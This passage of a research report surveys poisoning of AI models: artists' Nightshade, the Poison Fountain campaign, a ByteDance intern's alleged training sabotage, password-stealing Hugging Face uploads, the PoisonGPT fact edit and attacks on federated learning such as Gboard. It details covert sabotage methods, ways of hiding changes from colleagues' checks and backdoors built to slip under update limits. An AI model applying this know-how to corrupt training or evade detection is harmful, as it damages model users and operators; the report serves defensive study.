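Zhao compares Nightshade to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The best argument for the artists is that they alter only their own pictures, so a company that leaves those pictures alone comes to no harm. Cartoon Brew's *Artists Can Now Use Nightshade, A Tool That Corrupts Image-Generating AI Models* points out that the project is not anti-AI and that its developers want companies to get permission before training on people's work.

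Critics have likened Nightshade to a cyberattack, DailyAI reports. A poisoned image generator also fails users who had no part in taking artists' pictures. Nightshade could also harm a small developer who downloaded a dataset in good faith and could not tell which pictures were poisoned. These harms are real, but they are small when a user asks for a dog and gets a cat. A company can also reduce them by testing its generator before release, and it chose to use the pictures without asking. Nightshade is therefore closer to self-defence than to sabotage, as long as artists use it on their own work and companies have a practical way to avoid it.

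Poison Fountain is harder to defend on these grounds. The faulty code exists only to cause damage, so the site owners are not protecting it from theft. If the project worked, it would also harm people who relied on a model's code without knowing it was faulty. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns that the wider movement to poison AI carries a "huge risk of collateral damage".

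The group could reply that it is defending humanity, which would justify much more harm than defending a picture would. But even if AI is dangerous, that argument works only if poisoning makes it less dangerous, and a model that writes faulty code without warning might be a greater hazard than one that writes good code. The group would also need some chance of slowing AI development, and a company could prevent the slowdown by filtering out the poisoned material.

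Others question whether poisoning achieves anything as a protest. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate AI models, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online. For artists, whether the protest works depends partly on whether companies change their behaviour. A million downloads might pressure a company to negotiate even if its engineers can remove the poison from every picture.

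A company can meet the artists' demand by buying licences or not training on their work, and they would then have less reason to poison it. Poison Fountain's organisers object to machine intelligence itself, so a company can't satisfy them while it continues to build AI.

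## Sabotage by an insider and malicious models on public sites

Poison Fountain's faulty code has to get past a company's filters before it can affect a model, but someone who works on the training itself does not. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with a research team's training runs.

### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, rumours spread through Chinese chat groups that a ByteDance intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance responded the next day, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. It confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model's training, but called the figures exaggerated. The intern had worked in the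 team that develops its advertising technology. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

The sabotage therefore affected training in a research project, not a product that people used. ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage, since its chatbot Doubao was the most popular in China. But even the former colleagues who accuse the intern of much more name only two projects, the image and video generators LlamaGen and Goku.

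In November, ByteDance gave his surname, Tian, in an internal notice and attributed his actions to dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. According to Chen's later article, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, the company sued because he repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company demanded 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, especially for such a large sum.

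The court ordered Tian Keyu to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages sought, and to forfeit all his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which summarises a ruling that Bloomberg saw. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

On a podcast on 12 October 2026, Tian said that a new intern had been taking other people's computing power and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader did nothing about it. He said he therefore had GPT write a program that stopped or froze the new intern's work. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as insisting that this was not poisoning. He accepts the damages and says he should bear the consequences of his mistake, but denies being the villain described in the rumours.

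The same day, former colleagues published a much more serious account under their own names. The three versions differ on almost everything:

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to 30 July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to disrupt training | Stopped or froze programs about five times | Altered parameters and training code, and installed a hidden way to send commands to the machines |
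| Whose work | A research project | One intern's | The LlamaGen and Goku teams' |

iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked some of the witnesses' public profiles and found that two were joint first authors of Goku. They were in a position to know what happened, but they are also the injured party. Tian had not answered their detailed claims by 15 October, when Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warned readers that the technical evidence came from one side.

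Tian has reasons to minimise what he did. He had just raised nearly 30 million dollars for a start-up, and he now admits to conduct that he denied in 2024. An early press account also fits his colleagues' version better. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) cites the Chinese outlet Jiemian as reporting that training became unstable and fell short of expectations, and that ByteDance's engineers could not find the cause. Stopping a program would not produce a disappointing model. However, Jiemian may have relied on the same colleagues. The ruling doesn't settle the matter, because an intern who froze a colleague's program five times would also have broken his contract.

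All sides agree that competition for computing power caused the dispute. Tian described his conduct to Bloomberg as a "vigilante act" that freed GPUs for other researchers. Huxiu objects that the first project he allegedly attacked used fewer than a hundred GPUs, when nobody was monopolising them, and that corrupted training runs waste computing power instead of freeing it. Both objections assume that the colleagues' account is accurate. An anonymous report from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, accuses him of trying to eliminate competing research and take all the resources for his own. His project won that award at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences.

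By Tian's account, he acted on a grievance, so he would have had no reason to continue once the other intern stopped taking GPUs. According to the anonymous report, he wanted an advantage over rival projects, which would have given him a reason to continue as long as they existed. Either way, he needed access to carry out the sabotage. He said on the podcast that ByteDance quickly revoked his permissions when it caught him, and that he could no longer log in to anything.

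### How altered training code ruins a model

Tian's colleagues accuse him of model poisoning. Junze (2026), in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？*, summarises their evidence, which includes files they say they found in his personal directory. Tian admits to stopping programs, which is not poisoning, because a stopped program learns nothing false and his colleagues can restart it from the last saved copy of the model.

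For LlamaGen, he allegedly added random noise to the parameters of the component that turns captions into numbers. The image generator would then have learned from garbled captions. Another alleged change affected the optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the parameters. In its simplest form, an optimiser does this at every step:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta g$$

Here w is a parameter, g is the slope of the model's error at that point, and η is the step size. Suppose w is 2, its ideal value is 3, and the error is the square of the distance between them, which is 1. The slope is −2. With a step size of 0.1, the optimiser moves w to 2.2, and the error falls to 0.64. If someone changes the minus sign in the formula to a plus, w moves to 1.8, the error rises to 1.44, and each further step makes the model worse.

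A malicious client in federated learning can do something similar by reversing the sign of its update, but the honest clients' updates partly cancel it out. At ByteDance, the alleged change was in the training code, so nothing offset it.

Engineers notice when a model gets steadily worse, but several of the other alleged changes would have made the cause harder to find. Tian is said to have doubled the size of the steps while the logs still showed normal values. Training programs shuffle their data in an order determined by a fixed number, so that engineers can replay a failed run exactly. He allegedly replaced this number with the current time, which made every run different. Another alleged change very occasionally made one machine skip a step in which it had to coordinate with the others, and the whole job would freeze as if the hardware were faulty.

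According to the anonymous report, he made changes inside containers, which are packaged copies of a software environment, where the team's system for tracking code changes did not record them. He also reportedly attended the meetings where colleagues discussed the failures, then revised his code to evade the checks they were planning. Bursztein's advice to give attackers little feedback is hard to follow when the attacker attends such meetings.

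### Model files that steal passwords

Jiemian also reported that the intern had exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to insert destructive code into models that his team shared. Wu does not explain the vulnerability, but shared models are a convenient place to hide code. Some file formats can contain program instructions as well as parameters, and a computer runs these instructions when it opens the file. Code can also be hidden in the separate script that many models come with to load them.

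Strangers can upload malicious models to public sites for others to download. Most of the malicious uploads that security companies find attack the user's computer rather than change what the model has learned. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a recent example, which the AI security company found on 7 May 2026. The upload imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied almost all of the official description, but added an instruction to run a script.

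The script first displayed fake training output to look like a normal loading program. On Windows machines, it then secretly downloaded another program that took screenshots and collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallet keys. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

Within 18 hours the upload was at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, so they don't reliably show how many people the thieves robbed. Of the accounts that liked the upload, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked computer-generated. This was a Sybil attack like the spammers' false votes at Hotmail, but it was meant to influence people choosing a model.

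HiddenLayer also found six uploads from 24 April with a nearly identical script. One account posted them all, under names that included well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One of the web domains involved had also distributed malware that researchers connected to a fake package on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. HiddenLayer therefore suspects a wider operation against people who download open-source software. The attackers probably used the models only to attract downloads.

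### PoisonGPT and the first man on the moon

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two researchers at the French company Mithril Security, showed in *PoisonGPT* how someone could upload a corrupted model. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, a public language model from the research group EleutherAI. Asked who had first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, but it still answered another question correctly.

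The researchers used a published editing method called ROME, which changes parameters directly, without any new training data. A language model's layers work partly like a reference book: a list of numbers representing a subject goes in, and a list representing facts about it comes out. A simplified version of the edit is:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Here W is the matrix of parameters in one layer, k is the vector that represents "first man who landed on the moon", and v is the output that leads the model to write "Yuri Gagarin". After the edit, the layer turns k into v. Its output for any vector at right angles to k doesn't change, because the added term is zero for those vectors. The vectors for real subjects are not exactly at right angles to each other, so ROME uses a more elaborate formula to protect other facts.

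As a demonstration, Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to a press article archived by the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not disclose that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers explained publicly what they had done.

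They ran both models on ToxiGen to check whether a standard test would expose the edit, and the accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, not whether they know history. A test that included the moon landing would have caught the error. The researchers also had a product to promote, a tool for proving where a model came from. But their main point holds, because nobody can test a model on every fact an attacker might change.

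### Do attackers prefer theft?

The thieves HiddenLayer found could have distributed altered models instead of a password stealer. That would have taken little skill, since Huynh and Hardouin altered a model with public code and only had to specify a subject and a false answer. The thieves probably chose passwords because they pay sooner. A cryptocurrency wallet is worth money as soon as one victim runs the script. An altered model earns nothing until somebody builds a product on it and a customer asks the right question, believes the answer, and acts on it in a way that profits the attacker. If each step happened one time in ten, only one download in 10,000 would pay.

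Sellers profit from changing what a chatbot recommends, but planted web pages suit them better than an altered model, which affects only people who download it or use a product built on it.

Even an insider with full access may be more interested in a company's computers than in its models. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing, surnamed Wang, who deleted 89 terabytes of training material, models and other files from his employer's servers in September 2024. Prosecutors found that he had promised an acquaintance the use of the company's computing power and deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. He had no interest in what the deleted models did. Criminals who control networks of hijacked phones may share his preference for quick money.

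Attackers may also be altering models without anyone noticing. Wang's employer discovered the deletion after 17 hours. If Tian's former colleagues are right, he corrupted their training for more than four months before anyone caught him, although they had the code, the machines and good reason to look. Outsiders who download a finished model have much less information to check. Security companies know how to look for the traces that password stealers leave, such as suspicious scripts and connections to known criminal servers, but a false fact planted in a model leaves no such traces. A user who notices it will probably take it for an ordinary language model mistake.

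The finds on Hugging Face are therefore good evidence that some criminals prefer theft, but they don't tell us much about how rare altered models are. Researchers could look for altered models by comparing each copy with the original, since even one edited fact changes some parameters. But developers also publish many legitimate variants. Of the six uploads HiddenLayer found from April, five were named as converted, merged or otherwise modified models, whose parameters would be expected to differ from the original's. To find a planted falsehood in such a model, a researcher might have to ask it about the subject the attacker had chosen.

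## Federated learning in production: reported attacks and test results

A malicious client in a federated system could reach far more people than an altered model on Hugging Face, because the operator may send the shared model to millions of phones. Researchers who study this danger usually name the same three deployments. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists next-word prediction in Google's keyboard app Gboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

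Gboard is the best documented of the three. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described more than twenty models that Google had trained for different languages and features, and estimated that 0.8 to 16.6 million devices were available to train each one. At least 6,500 phones send updates in every round, and training usually takes several thousand rounds. A phone can take part only while it is charging and has an unmetered connection.

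According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google now requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model it trains with federated learning. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would be almost the same if Google had left out any one person's data. It also affects poisoning, as explained below.

Google was still developing the system in September 2026. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes an English model trained with the help of trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that other software cannot read or alter. Training took three weeks, compared with two months for the previous model. Google tested the new model on some Gboard users, who typed about as fast as before.

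For the other two deployments, Shejwalkar and colleagues cited older evidence, an Apple paper from 2021 and a WeBank case study from 2019. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) still named both in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks, but that doesn't establish that either company runs the same system today.

### No confirmed attack in the wild

There appears to be no publicly confirmed real-world poisoning attack on any of these systems. Google's papers on Gboard deal mainly with protecting users' data rather than defending the model against attacks by users. Incident databases such as MITRE's list only attacks that somebody has noticed and reported, so they cannot rule out such an attack either.

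A paper's title is not evidence of an attack, even if it suggests that such attacks are well known. Evidence would have to identify the system and show what happened to it. Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025) promise examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles in their book chapter, *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, but they name no victim, attacker or date in the abstract. They write that each example includes "documented incidents, academic research, or industry reports", so a case study could consist entirely of academic research.

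In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (2020), Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal used data from real computers to study a system that learns which programs normally start which others and flags unusual combinations as possible signs of an intrusion. Each of 247 computers recorded its program launches for a day and sent a table of counts to a server, which combined the tables into a shared model.

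The researchers imagined an intruder who controls one of these computers and wants the system to ignore a particular combination on all of them. The intruder could make the shared model treat that combination as normal by overstating how often it occurred. The attack always succeeded when the researchers added 20 per cent to the number they had calculated, to allow for changes in the other computers' counts. False counts were easy to hide because honest ones varied so much. The average computer reported about 91,000 launches, but one reported 5.6 million, a quarter of the total. A limit on how much each computer could contribute, like the one Bursztein recommended for spam reports, would have made the attack harder.

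This was a test by researchers, and the model was much simpler than Gboard's. But a real attacker would have a plausible motive, since an intruder gains directly when a security system stops raising the alarm. Kirichenko and colleagues also noted that there had been almost no high-profile press stories about major data-poisoning incidents.

### What could hide an attack

A company might not notice a successful attack on its federated model. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could have reached 85 per cent accuracy but reaches only 80 because of an attack. The company has no uncorrupted copy to compare it with, so it may believe that 80 per cent is the best it can do.

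Training also fails without an attack. When Xu and colleagues tried adjusting one setting automatically on Gboard's German model, the model learned nothing in the first 1,000 rounds. Google's engineers knew what they had changed, but an engineer who saw only the lack of progress could not have known whether a bad setting or sabotage had caused it.

Secure aggregation, which Google used for two of the models that Xu and colleagues describe, would make it harder to investigate a suspected attack because it hides the individual updates. Even without it, the server never receives the data behind an update. An unusual update might come from an attacker, a faulty phone or someone who writes in a rare dialect.

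Google would probably notice severe damage before releasing a model, because it tests new versions on a share of its users. In the 2026 trial, it measured how fast people typed and how often they changed Gboard's suggestions. These averages would reveal a generally bad model, but they would barely change if the model suggested the wrong word only after one rare phrase. Google could also have discovered an attack and kept it private.

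### How many phones an attacker would need

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that researchers had been testing unrealistic attacks. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and gave the attacker control of 20 to 50 per cent of them. Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25 per cent of them would take 250 million phones.

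They proposed much lower limits. For data poisoning, where the attacker only has to feed false examples to the app, they considered it practical to control up to 0.1 per cent of clients. For model poisoning, where the attacker has to break into the phone's software to send arbitrary updates, they put the limit at 0.01 per cent. They based these figures on surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop, not on a count of compromised phones.

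One way to get the phones is to buy them at about 25 dollars each. At that price, 0.01 per cent of a billion installations would cost 2.5 million dollars. But an attacker does not need to control a share of all installations, because Google trains each language model on a much smaller group of devices:

| Group of devices | Size | 0.01 per cent | Cost at 25 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gboard installations | 1 billion | 100,000 | 2.5 million dollars |
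| Largest group for one model | 16.6 million | 1,660 | 41,500 dollars |
| Spanish in Spain | 4.21 million | 421 | 10,525 dollars |
| Smallest group for one model | 0.8 million | 80 | 2,000 dollars |

This weakens the case for a single percentage limit. If the constraint on attackers is money, the 2.5 million dollars that buys 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would buy 12.5 per cent of the smallest group. A limit that is reasonable for English in the United States may therefore be far too low for a language with few users.

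The phones are only part of the cost. The attacker would also have to modify the phones' software, avoid Android's security checks and keep up with changes in Google's app and training tasks. Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that a team with these skills could instead steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. An attacker could also rent access to hijacked phones or plant malicious code in a popular app, but the 25-dollar figure does not cover the cost of either.

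### How often the server picks an attacker

Attackers in cross-device federated learning have to wait until the server picks one of their phones. If a share p of all clients is malicious and the server picks n clients at random, the probability that at least one of them is malicious is approximately:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Clients per round | 0.01 per cent malicious | 0.1 per cent malicious |
|---|---|---|
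| 50, as in one of the 2021 simulations | 0.5% of rounds | 5% of rounds |
| 6,500, as in Gboard | 48% of rounds | 99.9% of rounds |

Shejwalkar and colleagues attributed the robustness they found to the many rounds that include no attacker. This is true of their simulations, which used 25 or 50 clients per round, but a Gboard attacker with 0.01 per cent of the phones could expect to take part in almost half of the rounds. The many honest phones in each round would dilute the attacker's updates, but only if the server limits the size of updates.

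Phones are not really picked at random, because they have to be charging and connected. An attacker could keep phones plugged in day and night so that they are available more often than honest ones. Google partly prevents this by making each phone wait before it can take part again. For the Spanish model the wait was 24 hours, and in practice at least 313 rounds passed before the same phone returned, so a phone could take part at most about ten times in 3,000 rounds.

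### Results under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks on three tasks: recognising handwritten characters (a dataset called FEMNIST), classifying small photographs (CIFAR10) and classifying shopping records (Purchase). They began with the plain average, with no limit on the updates. The introduction to their paper gives these results:

| Task | Simulated clients | Accuracy with no attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
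|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that even the plain average is "highly robust". Most of the data poisoning results support this, but a ten-point loss of accuracy on FEMNIST does not. It raises the share of characters the model gets wrong by 60 per cent, from 16.6 to 26.6 per cent. This is serious by their own standard, because elsewhere in the paper they call a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 significant for a production system.

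The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the loss. Its results section gives a loss on FEMNIST of only about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning. These figures would fit the conclusion better, but they contradict those in the introduction, where model poisoning did far more damage than data poisoning.

In the FEMNIST simulation, attackers made up 0.01 per cent of the clients, or about three. With 50 clients per round and 500 rounds, the server would pick one of the three about twice during training. Being picked once can be enough for the attack to work, because nothing stops the attacker from multiplying an update by a number as large as 10²⁰. In the other two simulations, 0.01 per cent is less than one client, so those results cannot represent a fixed group of malicious devices.

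Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. If a model reaches 80 per cent by round 300 and an attacker then permanently ruins it, the recorded accuracy is still 80 per cent. This measure makes sense if the operator saves a copy after every round and goes back to the best one, but the result then shows how much the model learned before the attack rather than whether it could withstand one. The researchers wrote that under plain averaging, a single malicious client prevents any further learning as soon as the server picks it.

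### Norm bounding

A server can easily prevent such enormous updates by limiting their length, or norm. An update is a list of numbers, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Norm bounding leaves short updates alone and shrinks any update Δ that is longer than a limit τ:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

For example, the update (3, 4) has a norm of 5. If the limit is 2, the server multiplies both numbers by two fifths and gets (1.2, 1.6), which points in the same direction but is shorter. The server then averages the updates as usual.

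In the earlier example with three clients, C sent −4.0 and pulled the parameter from 2.0 down to 1.0, when honest updates would have raised it to 2.5. With a limit of 1.0, C's update would count as −1.0. The average of +0.4, +0.6 and −1.0 is zero, so the parameter would stay at 2.0. C could still cancel the other two clients' progress but not reverse it. C would have hardly any effect among 6,500 clients.

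In the 2021 study, no attack within the proposed limits reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point when the model was protected by norm bounding. Two more complicated rules did equally well. In a harder test, 0.1 per cent of clients, ten times the proposed limit, committed model poisoning over 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by just under 5 points with norm bounding but did not fall with the more complicated rules. This suggests that a patient attacker can slowly reduce the accuracy of a model protected only by norm bounding.

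Operators still have reasons to prefer the simple rule. The table shows how five rules performed on CIFAR10 when nobody was attacking:

| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Averages all the updates | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | Shrinks long updates, then averages | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, then averages | 86.6% |
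| Multi-Krum | Drops the updates least like the others, then averages | 86.2% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update most like the others | 46.9% |

Krum protects the model by discarding almost everything that honest clients have learned. Multi-Krum avoids most of this loss, but both rules compare every update with every other one. With 6,500 phones, the server would make about 21 million comparisons in each round, while norm bounding would need only one calculation per phone.

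### Why Gboard already limits updates

Google limits the size of Gboard's updates because differential privacy requires a limit on how much one person can change the model. Each phone shrinks its update by the same formula, and the server then adds random noise to hide what remains of any one person's influence. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reports a limit of 5.0 and 6,500 phones per round in live training with English-speaking users. A phone that keeps to this limit can move the average update by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008.

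This also protects against poisoning, because if one person's data can hardly change the finished model, neither can one malicious phone. However, the guarantee quickly weakens for groups. Google expresses its strength as a number, ρ, which should be small and was 0.81 for the Spanish model it deployed in 2022. For k phones that act together, the corresponding number is:

$$\rho_k = k^2 \rho$$

Ten phones would raise it to 81, which gives practically no guarantee against serious damage, though they might still be unable to do much.

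The protection also depends on whether the phone or the server applies the limit. In the procedures that Xu and colleagues published, the phone shrinks its own update before sending it. An attacker who has replaced the phone's software could skip this step. If the server sees individual updates, it can apply the limit itself when they arrive.

Under secure aggregation, Google's server cannot check the length of each phone's update, because it sees only the sum. The cryptographic arithmetic limits the numbers a phone can send, but the limit must be large enough to fit the sum of all the phones' updates, so a single malicious phone could in principle shift the sum as far as all the honest phones together. Google may have additional checks that it has not described. Trusted execution environments could help, because software inside one could check the length of each update without revealing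 the update to Google's staff.

### Backdoors under practical conditions

The 2021 study covered only untargeted attacks. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of backdoor on images, text and tables. They simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and compared the ideal conditions common in research with more practical ones. Under the practical conditions, clients had different kinds of data, worked at different speeds and sometimes lost their connection. The attackers could not choose when to take part or see honest clients' updates.

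These restrictions matter because some earlier attacks need several malicious clients in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the server picks ten clients out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance that at least four of those picked are malicious. If an attack needs the same client to take part in five particular rounds in a row, the chance of that happening is one in 100,000.

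Under ideal conditions, several backdoors worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the attacks were much less consistent, but some still worked. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack remained effective while three others mostly failed. On Purchase100, another attack worked well with one particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, which an operator would notice. On CIFAR10 and two text datasets, several backdoors still worked well.

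Chen and colleagues also used a stricter measure of success. They averaged the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training and recorded how much it fluctuated, whereas researchers often report the result after the final round, which may happen to be a good one for the attacker. Some attacks with high average success rates were very unstable, so an attacker could not count on the backdoor being present in the version the operator released.

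These results do not contradict those of 2021. Chen and colleagues let the attacker control 1 to 10 per cent of the clients, at least ten times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical, and used the plain average without norm bounding. Their findings have little relevance to a large system like Gboard, but more to a small federation with no defences. Their preprint is also unfinished. It omits the results for untargeted attacks and still contains a note from one author to another.

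In a comparison of 14 federated learning platforms, 11 listed no defence against poisoning, including WeBank's FATE. Six of the 14 are only simulators for research. Of the eight that companies can use for real deployments, two list a defence. Nine of the 11 platforms support differential privacy, which normally includes a limit on each update; the exceptions are FATE and ByteDance's FedLearner. The comparison covers only what developers get with the software. Operators can add their own defences, so it doesn't measure how well any particular deployment is protected.

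A defence that a platform offers is not always useful. IBM's platform includes Krum, an aggregation rule that nearly halved accuracy on CIFAR10 when there was no attack, so an operator might reasonably leave it off.

### Fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that production systems already prevent Sybil attacks. They argued that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before using federated learning. The advice is sensible, but the assumption excludes what may be the cheapest attack. If fake phones can join, as they did on Waze, the price of 25 dollars per device no longer applies.

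Google has a way to check whether a phone is genuine. Suliman, Leith and Halimi, in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, recorded the messages that Gboard sent from a test phone. When the app contacted the federated learning server, it included data from SafetyNet, a Google service that checks whether a device is genuine and whether its software has been tampered with. The researchers also found that Google's servers receive enough information to assign individual devices to a training group, so Google could probably exclude a phone that looked suspicious.

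The researchers had modified the phone in this test to gain full control of its software, which was a good reason to exclude it, but it still contacted the server and recorded federated learning activity. They were studying privacy and did not try to submit a false update, so it is unknown whether Google would have accepted one. Google's checks might stop many simulated phones but still miss real phones that their owners have carefully modified.

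### Backdoors that fit within the limits

Shejwalkar and colleagues chose untargeted attacks because these affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. But their review of earlier work gives a reason to worry more about backdoors. They wrote that mislabelling data alone can plant a backdoor even in a system with advanced defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack. They also cited an experiment by Bagdasaryan and others in which a backdoor in a next-word prediction model worked more than 90 per cent of the time under plain averaging.

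A backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour for a few inputs, so its update can be smaller and honest clients' updates may rarely counteract it. Zhang and colleagues describe one method that trains the backdoor on rare inputs while keeping every update within the norm limit. Another method mainly changes parameters that honest clients seldom use, so that later training rounds are less likely to erase the backdoor. Norm bounding still limits how far a few phones can push the model, but the 2021 results do not show how many phones these methods would need in a system like Gboard.

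A backdoor in Gboard could make it suggest a particular brand or insult after a chosen phrase. The harm would probably be small, because users can ignore the suggestion and the models that Xu and colleagues describe are limited to a fixed list of 10,000 to 30,000 words. In a credit model or an intrusion detector, a single wrong answer could be worth much more to the attacker.

Attackers can also evade defences that look for unusual updates. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, modified existing attacks so that they changed only a small part of the model. Many defences check an update's overall statistics, which look more normal if most of the update is harmless. The modified attacks evaded eight defences in simulations of federated learning across phones and across organisations. They increased the model's error rate by up to seven times, and more than doubled it on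 average.

This result makes it unwise to rely on a filter that tries to identify malicious clients. It is less of a problem for norm bounding, which restricts every client equally and doesn't have to recognise the attacker. The attack would threaten a system like Gboard only if it also worked when the attacker controlled about one phone in 10,000.

### Dishonest organisations

The arguments about buying phones do not apply to cross-silo federated learning. A bank in a federation of ten equal members takes part in every round and has a tenth of the weight, which is a thousand times the 0.01 per cent limit.

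Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that trained on data from their customers, some of whom supplied false data. The attack had a negligible effect, whether the malicious customers were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. They did not simulate an organisation that sends malicious updates itself. They considered such an attack impractical because the organisations have contracts and professionally maintained computers, and a dishonest organisation would risk a lawsuit or prosecution.

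These are good reasons to expect such attacks to be rare, but nobody has tested them as a defence. The antivirus companies also never established who had sent them altered samples. FATE lists only the plain average and no defence against poisoning, so a federation that used it without adding its own checks would depend largely on its members' honesty.

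## What the cases have in common and which attackers could threaten a federated system

There are no confirmed attacks on federated models, so any judgement about who might attack one has to start from attacks on other systems.

| Case and attacker | Motive | Access needed | Cost | Evidence | Proven effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18: spammers | Getting spam delivered | User accounts | Unknown | Google's confirmation | None published |
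| Hotmail, before 2010 lawsuit: alleged spammers | Getting spam delivered | User accounts | From 15 dollars per thousand accounts | Microsoft's allegations in court | None proven |
| Microsoft's antivirus software, 2013: unknown | Unknown, perhaps sabotage | Uploads to VirusTotal | Unknown | Microsoft's confirmation | False alarms affecting hundreds of thousands of customers |
| Ransomware variants, 2020: unknown | Unknown | Uploads to a sharing platform | Unknown | McAfee's observation of the upload | None on a model |
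| Tay, 2016: 4chan users and others | Amusement, ideology | A Twitter account | Nothing | Microsoft's confirmation of the attack, but not of any learning | Abusive tweets |
| Waze, 2016: a Maryland resident | A quieter street | The app | Nothing | His own account | Little or none |
| Waze and Google Maps, 2013–19: students, researchers, an artist | Research, art | Simulated or real phones | One computer, or 99 phones | Demonstrations | False traffic jams |
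| Chatbots, 2025–26: GEO vendors and clients | Sales | Web pages | About 520 dollars per keyword per quarter | Press reports, demonstrations | Recommendations of invented products in demonstrations |
| "Summarize" buttons, 2026: 31 companies | Sales | A link on their own websites | Free tools | Microsoft's findings | None measured |
| Pravda network, since 2023: pro-Russian website operators | Political influence; interest in chatbots uncertain | Websites | Unknown | Documented articles, alleged poisoning | Links and some false claims in chatbots' answers |
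| Nightshade, since 2024: artists | Protecting their work | Their own pictures | A free program | Laboratory results | None on a commercial model |
| Poison Fountain, 2026: activists | Damaging AI | Websites | Unknown | The group's announcement | None |
| ByteDance, 2024: an intern | Grievance or advantage | The team's code and computers | His time | ByteDance's confirmation of interference, alleged poisoning | Disruption of a research project |
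| PoisonGPT, 2023: researchers | Publicity for a security problem and a product | A Hugging Face account | Little | Demonstration | One false fact in an uploaded model |
| Hugging Face, 2026: thieves | Stealing passwords | A Hugging Face account | Unknown | HiddenLayer's analysis | Malware in an upload, but no altered model |

The ByteDance intern was the only attacker who needed access that outsiders don't have. Almost all the others used a channel open to any user or to anyone with a website.

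### Motive and type of attack

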